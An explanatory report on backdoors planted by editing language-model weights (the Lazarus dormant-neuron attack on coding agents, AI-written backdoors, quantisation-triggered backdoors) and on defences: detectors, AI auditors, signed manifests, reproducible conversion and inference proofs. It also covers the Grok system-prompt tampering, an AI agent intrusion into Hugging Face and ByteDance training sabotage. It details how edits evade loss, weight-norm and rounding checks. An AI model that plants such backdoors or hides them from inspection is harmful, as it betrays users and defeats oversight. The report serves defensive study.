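Some neurons barely affect a model's predictions on ordinary text. Zeng and colleagues switched off 128 carefully chosen neurons in the last layer of two models, and the models' predictions hardly changed. An attacker can use these dormant neurons to add new behaviour without disturbing what the model already does.

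Suppose the weather model has a dormant neuron that outputs 0 for every normal request. The model's score for "umbrella" is 1.38, which gives a probability of 0.80. An attacker rewrites the neuron so that it outputs 1 and subtracts 6 from the score when the request contains "marigold". The score then falls to −4.62 and the probability to 0.01, so the model recommends a sunhat. Without the trigger word, the neuron still outputs 0 and the loss stays the same.

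Lazarus uses about one neuron for each token in a command. The first neuron responds to the trigger, and each later one responds to the trigger followed by the part of the command already written. Seven neurons can hold only a short command, but a short command can download and run a longer program, as in Hu and colleagues' attack on pre-training data.

Zeng and colleagues prove that one neuron per token is enough if the model's internal state cleanly separates triggered inputs from normal ones. They also found this condition plausible in practice. In three models, a simple classifier could tell the two kinds of input apart with over 96% accuracy from the internal state just before the last layer.

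The central idea came from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, which discovered in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited individually and chained together. It was running Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since superseded.

### How reliably Lazarus works

The main experiments used a harmless command that printed a marker. In the tests below, the trigger was an ordinary string that already appeared in about half of the agents' recorded sessions. Zeng and colleagues inserted the command after the trigger in some sessions, left others unchanged, and used both to fit the edit. They then checked whether the edited model predicted the whole command in new sessions.

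| Model | Neurons edited | Sessions and prompts used to fit the edit | Success with trigger | Shift in normal predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

The edit changed only the last layer of the 8-billion-parameter model, where it altered about one in 1,700 of the more than 12,000 neurons.

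The edit succeeded less often on the 27-billion-parameter model, but that model's test was harder, so the result doesn't show that larger models are safer. The harder test included an agent program and some instructions that were absent from the fitting data, while the smaller model's test used a single agent program throughout. On the validation sessions used to choose the settings, the edit to the larger model succeeded 98.2% of the time.

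Agent programs differ in how they expect a model to format a command, so the attack is harder for someone who doesn't know which program the victim uses. Zeng and colleagues fitted a single edit of 60 neurons to 15 formats. The edited model produced a complete, correctly formatted command in 75% of triggered sessions with one agent program whose format was among the 15, 26% with another such program, and 40% with a program whose format was not included. In most of the failures with the second program, the command was right and only the punctuation around it was wrong.

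None of the edited models produced the command in recorded sessions without the trigger. In a separate test, the 8-billion-parameter model wrote its own responses instead of predicting the next token in a recording. It produced the command about 99% of the time with the trigger, but one version of the edit also produced it without the trigger in 0.14% of cases, or about three sessions out of 2,169. An agent that runs many sessions might therefore expose the backdoor eventually, although an attacker could probably reduce the risk by choosing a rarer trigger. No experiment followed a triggered agent through a complete task in which it acted freely.

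### What the loss and benchmarks reveal

The last column of the table gives the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the clean and edited models' next-token probabilities on inputs without the trigger. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it equals the expected rise in loss on text sampled from the clean model. A value of 0.0022 is less than a tenth of the rise in loss that Feng and colleagues measured when they ran a small model on noisy chips.

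A developer who recorded the checkpoint's loss could still notice a rise of 0.002, though comparing hashes would be easier. Someone who downloads an edited model from a stranger has no earlier loss to compare against, so the loss would look normal.

Banerjee and Aarne's check of the loss does catch a careless version of the attack. Before a final stage of refinement, the edit to the 8-billion-parameter model shifted the loss by 2.82 in one test, which would be hard to miss. Refining only the edited neurons cut the shift to 0.0022. But an attacker can also measure this shift and reduce it before releasing the model.

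Benchmarks also reveal little about these backdoors. Zeng and colleagues tested two edited versions of Qwen3.6-27B, one with a trigger in the user's request and one with a trigger that appeared later in the session.

| Test | Clean model | Trigger in request | Trigger later in session |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 61.7% | 57.5% | 60.4% |
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 65.8% | 65.4% | 65.8% |
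| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 46.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The drop on Terminal-Bench is from 41 completed tasks to 37, out of 88. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could explain the difference. Even if the drop is real, a developer who noticed it would have no particular reason to suspect a backdoor.

### Edits that a language model makes for $1.74

Lazarus took months of expert work to develop, even though an AI agent had the original idea. Liu and colleagues tested whether a cheap language model could plant a backdoor by itself. They gave DeepSeek Flash a small open model and several hundred labelled reviews, and told it in plain English to make the model label a positive review as negative when a particular symbol appears at the end of the prompt. DeepSeek Flash could inspect the weights, measure activity inside the model and test its edits, but it had no training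 tools and no hints about where to edit.

The attack succeeded in all 18 runs, on models with 0.8 to 3 billion parameters. The edited models mislabelled 99.2% of positive reviews that carried the trigger. The backdoor also worked on 97.6% of reviews from a second website whose reviews were not used in the editing. An average run took 16.5 minutes and cost $1.74.

Perplexity rose by only 0.43% on average, equivalent to a rise of about 0.004 in the loss. The average score on seven multiple-choice tests hardly changed. Scores on a mathematics test fell by 1.7 percentage points under strict marking, partly because the models left out a symbol required before the answer.

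The backdoors were less precise than these averages suggest, because some edited models also changed their answers in response to strings resembling the trigger. Liu and colleagues took models edited with business reviews and tested them on longer film reviews, where the largest increase in errors on such strings averaged 9.9 percentage points. An auditor could look for this effect, but would first have to guess roughly what the trigger looked like.

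In 17 of the 18 runs, DeepSeek Flash spread the edit over millions of weights. Ten of these edits changed the overall size of every affected weight matrix by less than 1%. In the other run, it rewrote a single neuron, or 0.0005% of the model's weights. An inspector who measures the overall change in each matrix could miss some of the spread-out edits but would probably find the single-neuron edit, which changed one matrix by 8.6%. The single-neuron edit would look negligible to an inspector who counts altered weights instead.

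The task was much easier than Lazarus's, because the model only had to choose the wrong one of two words. The same limit applies to an even stricter test in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (Wang, Lu and Li, 2026), which did not let the editing model see examples or run the model it was editing. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still planted a working backdoor in all three targets: a digit classifier, an image classifier and a half-billion-parameter language model that sorted news articles. In one version of the language model, it changed 0.02% of the weights, and accuracy on normal articles fell only from 94.8% to 94.5%. Training on poisoned data to plant the same backdoor changed 99.8% of the weights. Four other editing models succeeded on the digit classifier, but none succeeded on all three targets.

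A small edit can still be conspicuous. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) tried to make 18 models produce a short marker in response to a trigger. In Phi-2, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, changing about 0.0002% of the weights was enough and left its predictions on eight ordinary prompts almost unchanged. But an edit to Phi-4-mini raised its perplexity on the same prompts from 33 to nearly 10,900. Several other models never produced the marker in the main experiments. None of the edited models tested after rounding to 4 bits produced it either, so an ordinary conversion can break some edits, though an attacker who expects the conversion could allow for it.

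### Searching for an edit without a clean copy

The weather example shows that Lazarus is vulnerable because an edited neuron must have a strong enough effect to override the model's normal output, so its weights tend to be unusually large. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that uses the size of these weights and four similar measurements of the last layer. It doesn't require a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger.

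The detector was fitted to 151 checkpoints and tested on another 66, from a set of 114 edited checkpoints and 103 clean public ones. It caught 32 of the 35 edited checkpoints in the test (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of the 31 clean ones (9.7%). Three measurements based on how Lazarus works caught 80% of the edited checkpoints by themselves, with the same false positive rate. Two others, suggested by a language model, caught 91.4% but flagged 32.3% of the clean checkpoints.

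These samples are small, so by a standard statistical calculation, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 98%, and the false positive rate from about 2% to 26%.

A larger problem is that the test involved only Lazarus edits, and not other kinds such as the thinly spread ones that DeepSeek Flash tended to make. All 114 edited checkpoints came from three base models with two types of trigger each, and most differed only in the settings used to refine the edit. The random split therefore put checkpoints very similar to the test ones into the fitting data. The detector also examines only the last layer.

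Their results suggest that an attacker might evade detection by spreading the edit over more neurons. They prove that if Lazarus uses exactly one neuron per token and the edit pushes strongly enough, every edited neuron must have weights above a certain size. When the same effect is spread over more neurons, the minimum size for the largest of them falls. Detection might still work, but the strongest guarantee applies only to an attacker who uses as few neurons as possible.

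Zeng and colleagues also had two frontier models audit all 217 checkpoints. Each auditor had up to two hours per checkpoint and could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no clean copy for comparison.

| Auditor | Checkpoints | Called edited | Called clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
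| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

GPT-6 Astra never cleared a model, edited or clean, so a company that relied on it and blocked every undecided model would block almost everything. Claude Opus 5.5 gave more useful verdicts on clean models but cleared 41% of the edited ones. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) announces that frontier agents can identify the anomalous edits, which is true in most of these cases, but the announcement doesn't indicate how many they miss.

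Claude Opus 5 appeared to do better in an earlier trial, where it found all seven edited neurons in one model and recovered part of the command. But its instructions had included one of those neurons as an example, which was a large hint. Claude also mistook a normal feature of the clean model for tampering.

Tanveer built a more general scanner, Neural Sentinel, which tries rare tokens as possible triggers, looks for dangerous actions in the output, and classifies the model as backdoored, suspicious or clean. In a set of 22 models, it classified four of the five backdoored models correctly and marked the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. It is encouraging that no clean model was classified as backdoored, but Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules using models from this set. The scanner was no use for approving models, because it didn't classify any of them as clean.

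An inspector who has only the suspect model may have no general way to detect a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) summarises cryptographic proofs that an attacker who constructs the weights of certain kinds of neural network can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection of those weights. The proofs cover simple networks and some image models, so they don't establish the same limit for today's language models.

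According to a Korean news report, *MS, 휴면 뉴런 10개 미만 조작해 AI를 잠복 에이전트로…클로드 코드가 대부분 찾았다* (송, 2026), nobody had observed a real attack using Lazarus when Microsoft announced it. Detectors this uncertain provide little evidence about whether anyone has used it unnoticed.

### How many alarms would be true

Whether a false positive rate of 9.7% is tolerable depends on how common tampering is. Suppose a public site hosts 100,000 checkpoints and someone has tampered with one in 1,000. The combined Lazarus detector would catch about 91 of the 100 edited checkpoints. It would also flag about 9,670 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 91 of roughly 9,760 alarms would be true, or 0.9%. The general formula is:

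share of true alarms = p × T / (p × T + (1 − p) × F)

Here p is the share of checkpoints with tampering, T is the true positive rate and F is the false positive rate. The table applies the formula to each check at p = 0.001. A "suspicious" result from Neural Sentinel counts as an alarm.

| Check | Tampered models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined Lazarus detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 | 0.9% |
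| GPT-6 Astra | 83 of 114 | 1 of 103 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64 of 114 | 2 of 103 | 3% |
| Neural Sentinel | 5 of 5 | 17 of 17 | 0.1% |

The figures for the two auditors are based on only one and two false alarms respectively, so they could easily be several times too high or too low. For half of the combined detector's alarms to be true, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%. A test on 31 clean models can't establish a rate that low. Even a test on 3,000 clean models with no false alarms would only just show that the rate was probably below 0.1%.

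The combined detector's alarms are more likely to be true when a developer already suspects tampering. If an intruder has reached a storage system and probably altered one in ten of its checkpoints, about half of the alarms would be true. Weight inspection may therefore be more useful for investigating a known breach than for screening every model on a public site.

### Comparing the weights with a trusted copy

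An exact comparison with a trusted copy reveals any change, and raises no false alarms when the two files should be identical. Subtracting the weights would also locate Lazarus's seven neurons. So Banerjee and Aarne are right that weight tampering is easy to detect, provided the developer has a trustworthy copy and makes the comparison. A signed copy doesn't help if an insider edited the weights before anyone approved them.

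Even an imperfect comparison helps detect backdoors. In earlier experiments in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026), a frontier model examined small fine-tuned models, some with backdoors. It picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs when given one backdoored and one clean model together, but flagged only two of the 17 backdoored models when it judged each model alone.

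Users who download a fine-tuned or quantised model can usually compare it with, at most, the original model it was made from. Nearly all the weights may differ for legitimate reasons, so a difference alone does not prove tampering. Zeng and colleagues expect a backdoor like theirs to stand out because fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, while their attack, Lazarus, changes a few weights a lot.

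A small comparison by Tanveer partly supports this. Tanveer altered the same model in three ways and measured how many standard deviations the most unusual row of changed weights was from the average change. A direct edit scored 20.4 and altered three weight matrices. A backdoor from poisoned fine-tuning data scored 14.6 and altered 196, while harmless fine-tuning scored 14.1 and also altered 196. The chosen threshold of 3 flagged all three versions. A stricter threshold could have separated the direct edit from harmless fine-tuning, but could hardly have separated the poisoned version from it. One example of each is only slight evidence, but it fits the view that direct edits are easier to detect than poisoned data when the original model is available.

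Two other studies from late 2026 tried to work out what a change in the weights does. Both used backdoors planted by fine-tuning on poisoned data, so their success rates may not apply to direct edits.

Bulut fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a small language model, to write code that sent web requests to the wrong address when a trigger appeared. A script then produced a one-page list of the words most affected by the change in weights, and a language model compared this list with a description of what the fine-tuning was supposed to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models, correctly described the change in all 40, and wrongly flagged seven of 320 clean ones. This false positive rate of 2.2% comes from a much larger sample than the others, but if one model in 1,000 were backdoored, only about 4% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

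The method never found a backdoor that altered a single character of the address, and it flagged none of 48 backdoored adapters, which are small add-ons that modify a model without retraining all its weights. A behavioural comparison that needed little computation did better. When the language model was instead given a list of differences between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. In these small models, the backdoor evidently affected predictions slightly even without its trigger, and comparing probabilities with those of a trusted original revealed this.

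Khilar tried to recover the trigger itself. The method measures how strongly the change in the weights acts on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with those from several clean fine-tuned versions of the same original model. The comparison is essential because harmless fine-tuning tends to amplify many of the same tokens. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. An auditor could then test likely phrases containing that token.

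Khilar also tested an attacker who penalised the tell-tale pattern during training. The method then failed on both backdoors at every strength of penalty, while the backdoors still worked every time and accuracy on normal inputs didn't change. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew the method, and Zeng and colleagues report no test of an edit designed to evade their detector.

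## Replacing the model, its converted copy or its instructions

In a swap attack, an attacker who can write to a model's files replaces the legitimate model with a compromised one they trained elsewhere. This allows far more freedom than poisoning the training data or editing the weights. Poisoned web text has to get past filters, and rewriting a few neurons can store only a short command. An attacker planning a swap can train on any data for as long as the budget lasts, run the known detectors on the result, and start again if one of them flags it.

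The substitute has to be good enough that users don't notice a difference. With an open model this is fairly easy, because the attacker can download the genuine weights and train them further. With a secret model, the attacker must first steal the weights or do the extra training inside the company. The attacker also needs write access somewhere between the approved checkpoint and the machine that runs the model for users.

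None of that work helps the substitute pass a hash check, which takes only minutes. Banerjee and Aarne therefore want developers to verify signed checkpoints at each stage of development, not only at release.

### Signing every part of a model

A large model usually consists of several files. To sign it, the producer computes a hash of each file, lists the hashes in a manifest with the model's name and version, and signs the manifest with a private key. The user needs the producer's public key from a source that the attacker doesn't control. Before loading the model, the user verifies the signature, recomputes every hash and compares it with the manifest. The user should not load the model if a hash differs or if a file is missing or has been added. The user must also check the version, because an attacker could otherwise supply an outdated model with a genuine signature.

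The manifest has to cover everything that affects the model's behaviour. In *BADENGRAM*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) attacked a part of the model that a narrower check could miss. Some recent models have a large table of learned values beside the main network. The model uses short sequences of words in the input to look up rows in the table, and a gate controls how strongly those values affect its calculations. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, has a table of about 51 billion. Fogel and colleagues retrained only the six tensors (arrays of weights) that connect the table to the main network. These tensors contain 0.019% of the model's parameters.

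They made two backdoored versions and tested each on harmful requests from a different benchmark. With the trigger, the first complied with 47.8% of 115 requests and the second with 64.0% of 50. Without it, they complied with 0.9% and 0%. The second version answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, and the original model answered 87.

Fogel and colleagues then built a verifier that checks a model against a signed manifest. It accepted the original checkpoint and rejected the attacked one, flagging exactly the six altered tensors. Checking only the main network or only the table would have missed the attack. If a developer distributes the table separately, the manifest also has to link it to the right version of the main network. Fogel and colleagues expect companies to guard such tables less strictly than the main weights because they update the tables more often.

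They list three things that the verifier can't catch:

- a model that was already malicious when its producer signed it
- a compromise of the signing system or of the process that builds the model
- a change made in memory after the check, such as a flipped bit.

Users can also trust the wrong signature. In one attack that Fogel and colleagues describe, the attacker alters a model, signs it again and distributes it, for example through a malicious mirror site. The new signature is valid, so only a user who requires the original developer's key would notice. Many users can't require that key, because the file they want came from someone else.

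### The copy that people run

People who run a language model on their own computer usually download a quantised copy, often made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature covers only the original. Whoever converts the model can sign the copy, but that proves only who made it. A dishonest converter could add a backdoor and then sign the result.

A better check is to repeat the conversion. If an independent party starts from the same original, uses the same settings and gets the same file bit for bit, the converter cannot have secretly edited the model. Ordinary users wouldn't have to do this themselves, since a few independent parties could publish their results in a public log that nobody can alter undetected. The Debian project already makes over 96% of its software packages reproducible in this way, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026),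 which tested whether the approach could work for language models.

One study examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on Hugging Face that use GGUF, a common format for quantised models. Two contained no model weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. For 148, the original weights and other data appeared to be available, and only a record of the software version and build settings was missing. The GGUF format has no field for those settings. Nineteen repositories gave the software version in their descriptions, but none gave the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting.

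Rounding can change the result even when everyone is honest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.11 − 1.36. If it rounds after multiplying, it gets 1.37 − 1.36 = 0.01. If it rounds only at the end, it gets 0.0053. Compilers differ in when they make the computer round, depending on the processor. During quantisation, such differences can alter the scale the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the numbers it stores.

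The problem is easier than the score of 0 out of 198 suggests. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight quantised files from four of the repositories. Using only the published information, they reproduced one. After adding two missing details, the rounding setting and the precision used for each tensor, they reproduced seven of the eight on a standard PC processor. The eighth came from an older version of the conversion software, and none of the six configurations they tried matched it.

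A third input, the calibration file, has to come from the converter. Many conversions use this file, which records how much each weight matters when the model processes sample text. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and got slightly different values, and using them changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

For new copies, the remedy is to change one compiler setting. In tests, this made two types of processor produce identical files in all four quantised formats compared. Quality hardly changed, with perplexity rising from 10.744 to 10.750. As of September 2026, the main conversion program still didn't use this setting by default.

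### Edits that hide among rounding differences

When an exact match is impossible, a verifier has to decide whether tampering caused the differences between two files. Liu and Tsai tested how well this could work on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Changing only the rounding setting altered 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Changing a stored number by one step, the smallest edit an attacker can make to it, typically moved the weight by 0.27 standard deviations, about 20 times as far.

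They therefore counted the weights that had moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations. When the verifier knew which build settings to compare, this test reliably caught random one-step edits to as few as 0.02% of the weights. When the verifier had to allow for several possible settings, the edits had to affect about 0.2% of the weights to be caught reliably, so nearly two million random edits could pass as rounding differences. A second test looked for the largest single change and caught an attacker who made only a few big edits.

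An attacker can choose which weights to change instead of picking them at random. About 4.7 million of the weights had such small steps that an attacker could change all of them without failing either test, though these edits have little effect. Targeted edits did more. Liu and Tsai made small changes, all below the threshold, to the weights that represent a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A similar edit changed the answer to a factual question, but a third, aimed at "two plus two equals", failed. These are single wrong answers, much less serious than a backdoor that runs a command, but they show that passing the statistical test doesn't guarantee a model is free of tampering.

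Reproducing a random sample of the file doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose an attacker alters ten of a model's four million blocks of weights and the verifier checks 1% of the blocks. The chance of checking at least one altered block is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. Reproducing the whole file would expose even one changed bit, so it would catch an edit as small as Lazarus's seven neurons if the converter had added it.

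### Backdoors that appear only after quantisation

Reproducing the converted file doesn't help if the original model already contains a backdoor. An honest conversion carries the backdoor into the copy, so anyone who repeats the conversion gets a matching file with the same backdoor.

Some attackers exploit the conversion itself by preparing an original model that behaves well at full precision but misbehaves once someone quantises it. This works because rounding changes the weights predictably. In the weather model, suppose 50 weights of 0.04 each favour "umbrella" and one weight of −1 favours "sunhat". The score is 50 × 0.04 − 1 = 1, which gives "umbrella" a probability of 0.73. If quantisation stores weights in steps of 0.1, each 0.04 becomes 0, so the score falls to −1 and the probability falls to 0.27. In an ordinary model, rounding moves some weights up and others down, and the effects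 largely cancel, but an attacker arranges the weights so that the effects add up.

An audit of the original could therefore find nothing, and both its signature and the conversion would pass every check. Auditing the quantised copy that people will use is the obvious precaution. Liu and Tsai cite several demonstrations of such attacks, but when they ran the published code for one of them on a model with half a billion parameters, the attack didn't work. The technique may be less dependable than the demonstrations suggest, although one preliminary attempt is weak evidence.

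Some defences disrupt the hidden behaviour by rounding the weights differently. Liu and Tsai point out that this conflicts with exact reproduction, because the defended copy no longer matches the standard conversion. A publisher would have to document the defence as another step that anyone rebuilding the copy can repeat.

The converter also supplies parts of the file other than the weights, such as the chat template, which arranges the conversation into the format the model expects. Researchers have hidden backdoors in the template without changing any weights. A manifest can record which template and calibration file the converter used, but someone still has to inspect them.

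### Proving which model answered

Someone who uses a model over the internet has no file to check. The company running it could substitute a cheaper model, or an intruder could load an altered one. *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for the user to check the server's work without running the model.

As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces intermediate values. The server computes a short tag, called a commitment, from these values and sends it with the answer. The user then picks some of the values and asks the server to reveal them, with a proof that they match the commitment. The user recalculates those values with the genuine model's weights and compares the results. The server has to send the commitment before it knows which values the user will check, so it can't compute only those correctly.

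The table compares this method with three earlier ones on LLaMA2-13B, an open model that took about 10.2 seconds to produce an answer in the test.

| Method | Added server time | Checking time | Graphics memory needed by the user | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 803 s | 3.95 s | None | 100% |
| SVIP | 0.0017 s | 0.0056 s | 1.4 GB | 67% |
| TOPLOC | 0.141 s | 0.081 s | 71.3 GB | 82.6% |
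| TensorCommitments | 0.0986 s | 0.012 s | None | 96.0% |

zkLLM proves every operation, which explains both its perfect score and its 13-minute delay. SVIP relies on a separately trained classifier. TOPLOC compares a fingerprint of the last layer, so the user has to run the whole model again. TensorCommitments added 0.97% to the server's time, and checking took the equivalent of another 0.12%. On three newer models with 9 to 14 billion parameters, the server's overhead stayed below 1% and the detection rate was between 94.9% and 96.3%.

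Those rates apply to the attacks that Baser and colleagues tried, which included adding noise inside the model and tampering with prompts. Their method checks only a sample, so an attack that disturbs fewer values is harder to catch. They prove that, apart from a negligible chance of breaking the cryptography:

chance of detection ≥ p × (1 − (1 − r)^k)

Here p is the chance that the user checks a layer containing errors, r is the share of that layer's values that are wrong by more than the tolerance, and k is the number of values checked. If p is 0.5, r is 1% and the user checks 100 values, the guaranteed chance of detection is only about 32%. A dormant backdoor may produce no detectable errors until its trigger appears, so an occasional check of ordinary answers could easily miss it.

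The user also needs trustworthy weights to compare against. The comparison works better for an open model that someone else hosts than for a company's secret model, whose weights an outside auditor would have to hold. Even a perfect proof that the named model produced an answer is no evidence that the model itself is sound.

### Impostors on model hubs

Attackers can upload a fake model to a public hub and persuade people to download it, without replacing the genuine one. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model, with a similar name and a nearly identical description. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository contained a program that downloaded password-stealing software onto Windows computers. It was among the most popular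 repositories on Hugging Face before the site removed it.

The number of victims is unclear. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, but it also cites HiddenLayer's view that someone almost certainly inflated the count to make the repository look legitimate. The attack used ordinary malware against users' computers and didn't depend on altered weights. The same disguise would work for a backdoored model, as the PoisonGPT demonstration suggested in 2023.

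A signature would have protected only people who checked that it was OpenAI's. The impostor could have added a valid signature to the fake repository under its own name. Users or their software need to know in advance who should have signed a model, and reject the model if that signature is missing.

An intruder inside the hub could do more harm, because people would download the altered model from the correct page. In July 2026, an intruder used a malicious dataset to run code on Hugging Face's servers, collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system running on an unknown model. The agents turned out to be OpenAI's models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

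Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and it verified that its published software packages were clean. The first finding is weaker because it depends on how thoroughly the company looked. If developers had signed their models with keys stored outside Hugging Face, users could have checked their own copies without relying on the company's investigation.

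Liu and Tsai name two existing schemes for signing models, Sigstore's model signing and the one Nvidia uses for its NGC catalogue, and say the industry is still adopting them. Their survey tested whether outsiders could reproduce popular models and did not count how many publishers sign them. None of the signing and record-keeping standards they examined requires publishers to tie a quantised copy to its calibration file, or to describe the build settings well enough for someone else to recreate them.

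### Unauthorised changes to Grok's system prompt

An attacker can make an unaltered model follow their instructions by changing its system prompt. This takes a few words of plain English and no training or knowledge of the weights. Someone did this to Grok, xAI's chatbot on X, at least twice in 2025.

In February 2025, someone instructed Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*, Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, blamed an employee acting alone and said the company reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The Decoder reports that xAI said the employee had previously worked at OpenAI.

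The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Users noticed, and Grok told some of them that it had instructions to address the topic. CNBC Africa reported that CNBC's reporters got the same responses using several accounts. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before it explained the replies, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. xAI didn't name the person who had made the change.

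xAI already required a review of changes to the prompt, and someone had bypassed it. In the statement that VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces, the company promised further checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised a monitoring team working around the clock, and began publishing Grok's system prompts on the software-sharing site GitHub. heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* notes that xAI never explained how the change had initially gone unnoticed inside the company.

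Of these measures, a review that one person can't bypass would do most to prevent another change. Outsiders can examine the published prompt, but they can't tell whether the server is using it. Users of quantised models face the same gap between the approved version and the one that runs. xAI could narrow this gap for its prompt by including the text in a signed manifest and having the server reject any prompt that doesn't match. Someone other than the prompt's author would then need to approve the manifest.

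Users caught both changes quickly, but both were easy to see. The May instruction affected answers on all kinds of subjects, and people could learn of it by asking Grok. An attacker could instead limit an instruction to one company's requests and tell the model to keep it secret. Few users would receive an altered answer, and those who did would have little reason to suspect the prompt. Banerjee (2025) rated hidden prompt messages a highly plausible route to a secret loyalty, which seems reasonable given how easily someone at xAI got around the review.

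## Sabotage of training code by an insider

Whoever changed Grok's system prompt altered a few lines of text given to a finished model. Someone with similar access can alter the program that trains a model. The training data stays exactly as the developer approved it, and the attacker doesn't have to touch a stored checkpoint, because the altered program produces the bad weights that are saved in it. Hashing the data and signing each checkpoint therefore won't reveal the attack.

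Real cases are rare. The best known happened in 2024 at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, and the people involved still disagree about much of what happened.

### The ByteDance case

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously" interfering with model training in a research project. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial projects, online business or large models (Rogelberg, 2024, *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'*). Posts on Chinese social media had claimed damage to more than 8,000 GPUs and losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims "seriously exaggerated".

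ByteDance then sued the intern. According to TechNode, it alleged that the intern was unhappy with how the team shared its resources and tampered with code in June and July 2024 for that reason. It asked for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) in damages, 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology.

Former colleagues alleged more than the company did. In an anonymous statement that ChinaTalk translated in *ByteDance Intern Suxtnets 8000 GPUs*, they accused the intern of changing the source code of PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, and of altering colleagues' model weights. They also said he used a checkpoint to open a hidden way into the system. An unsigned report, *Ethical Challenges Related to the NeurIPS 2024 Best Paper Award*, also alleges that he made the PyTorch changes inside containers (packaged software environments), where the team's version-control system didn't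 record them. The company's internal notice, as South China Morning Post described it in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages*, mentions tampering with code but not with weights or checkpoints.

The intern, Tian Keyu, at first denied everything. According to a company insider whom Xu (2024) cited in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance ...*, he blamed another intern and reported the accusations to the police as defamation. In a podcast in October 2026, Tian admitted that he had used a program written by GPT to stop or jam another intern's programs. He said this intern had been taking computing power from quieter colleagues, and he rejected the word "poisoning".

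The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and made Tian forfeit his wages, but rejected ByteDance's claims for 8 million yuan and an apology. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (凤凰网, 2026). The press accounts of the ruling establish that Tian broke his contract, but not what his code did or for how long.

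### Months of faults that looked ordinary

ByteDance dates the interference to June and July 2024. Tian says he intervened about five times in about ten days. *田柯宇"投毒"疑云* (凤凰网, 2026) reports that he denied the interference was continuous but then conceded that in a sense it was. Five former colleagues signed a longer statement, published soon after the podcast, that dates the sabotage from March to the end of July. *AI创业，道德有价值吗？* (虎嗅网, 2026) compares the accounts.

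The colleagues say the first target was LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs. They allege that Tian added random noise to a text-processing model it relied on, then rescaled the result so its overall size looked normal. The project's lead spent weeks checking training settings and storage. The problem disappeared when he downloaded a fresh copy of the weights from Hugging Face, but nobody suspected sabotage until months later, according to *双面田柯宇* (虎嗅网, 2026).

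If this account is accurate, it is a real case of weight noising, one of Banerjee and Aarne's two examples of attacks that are easy to detect. The damage was obvious, as they would expect, but the team mistook it for a technical fault. Comparing the file's hash with that of the public original would probably have shown within minutes whether the file had been changed.

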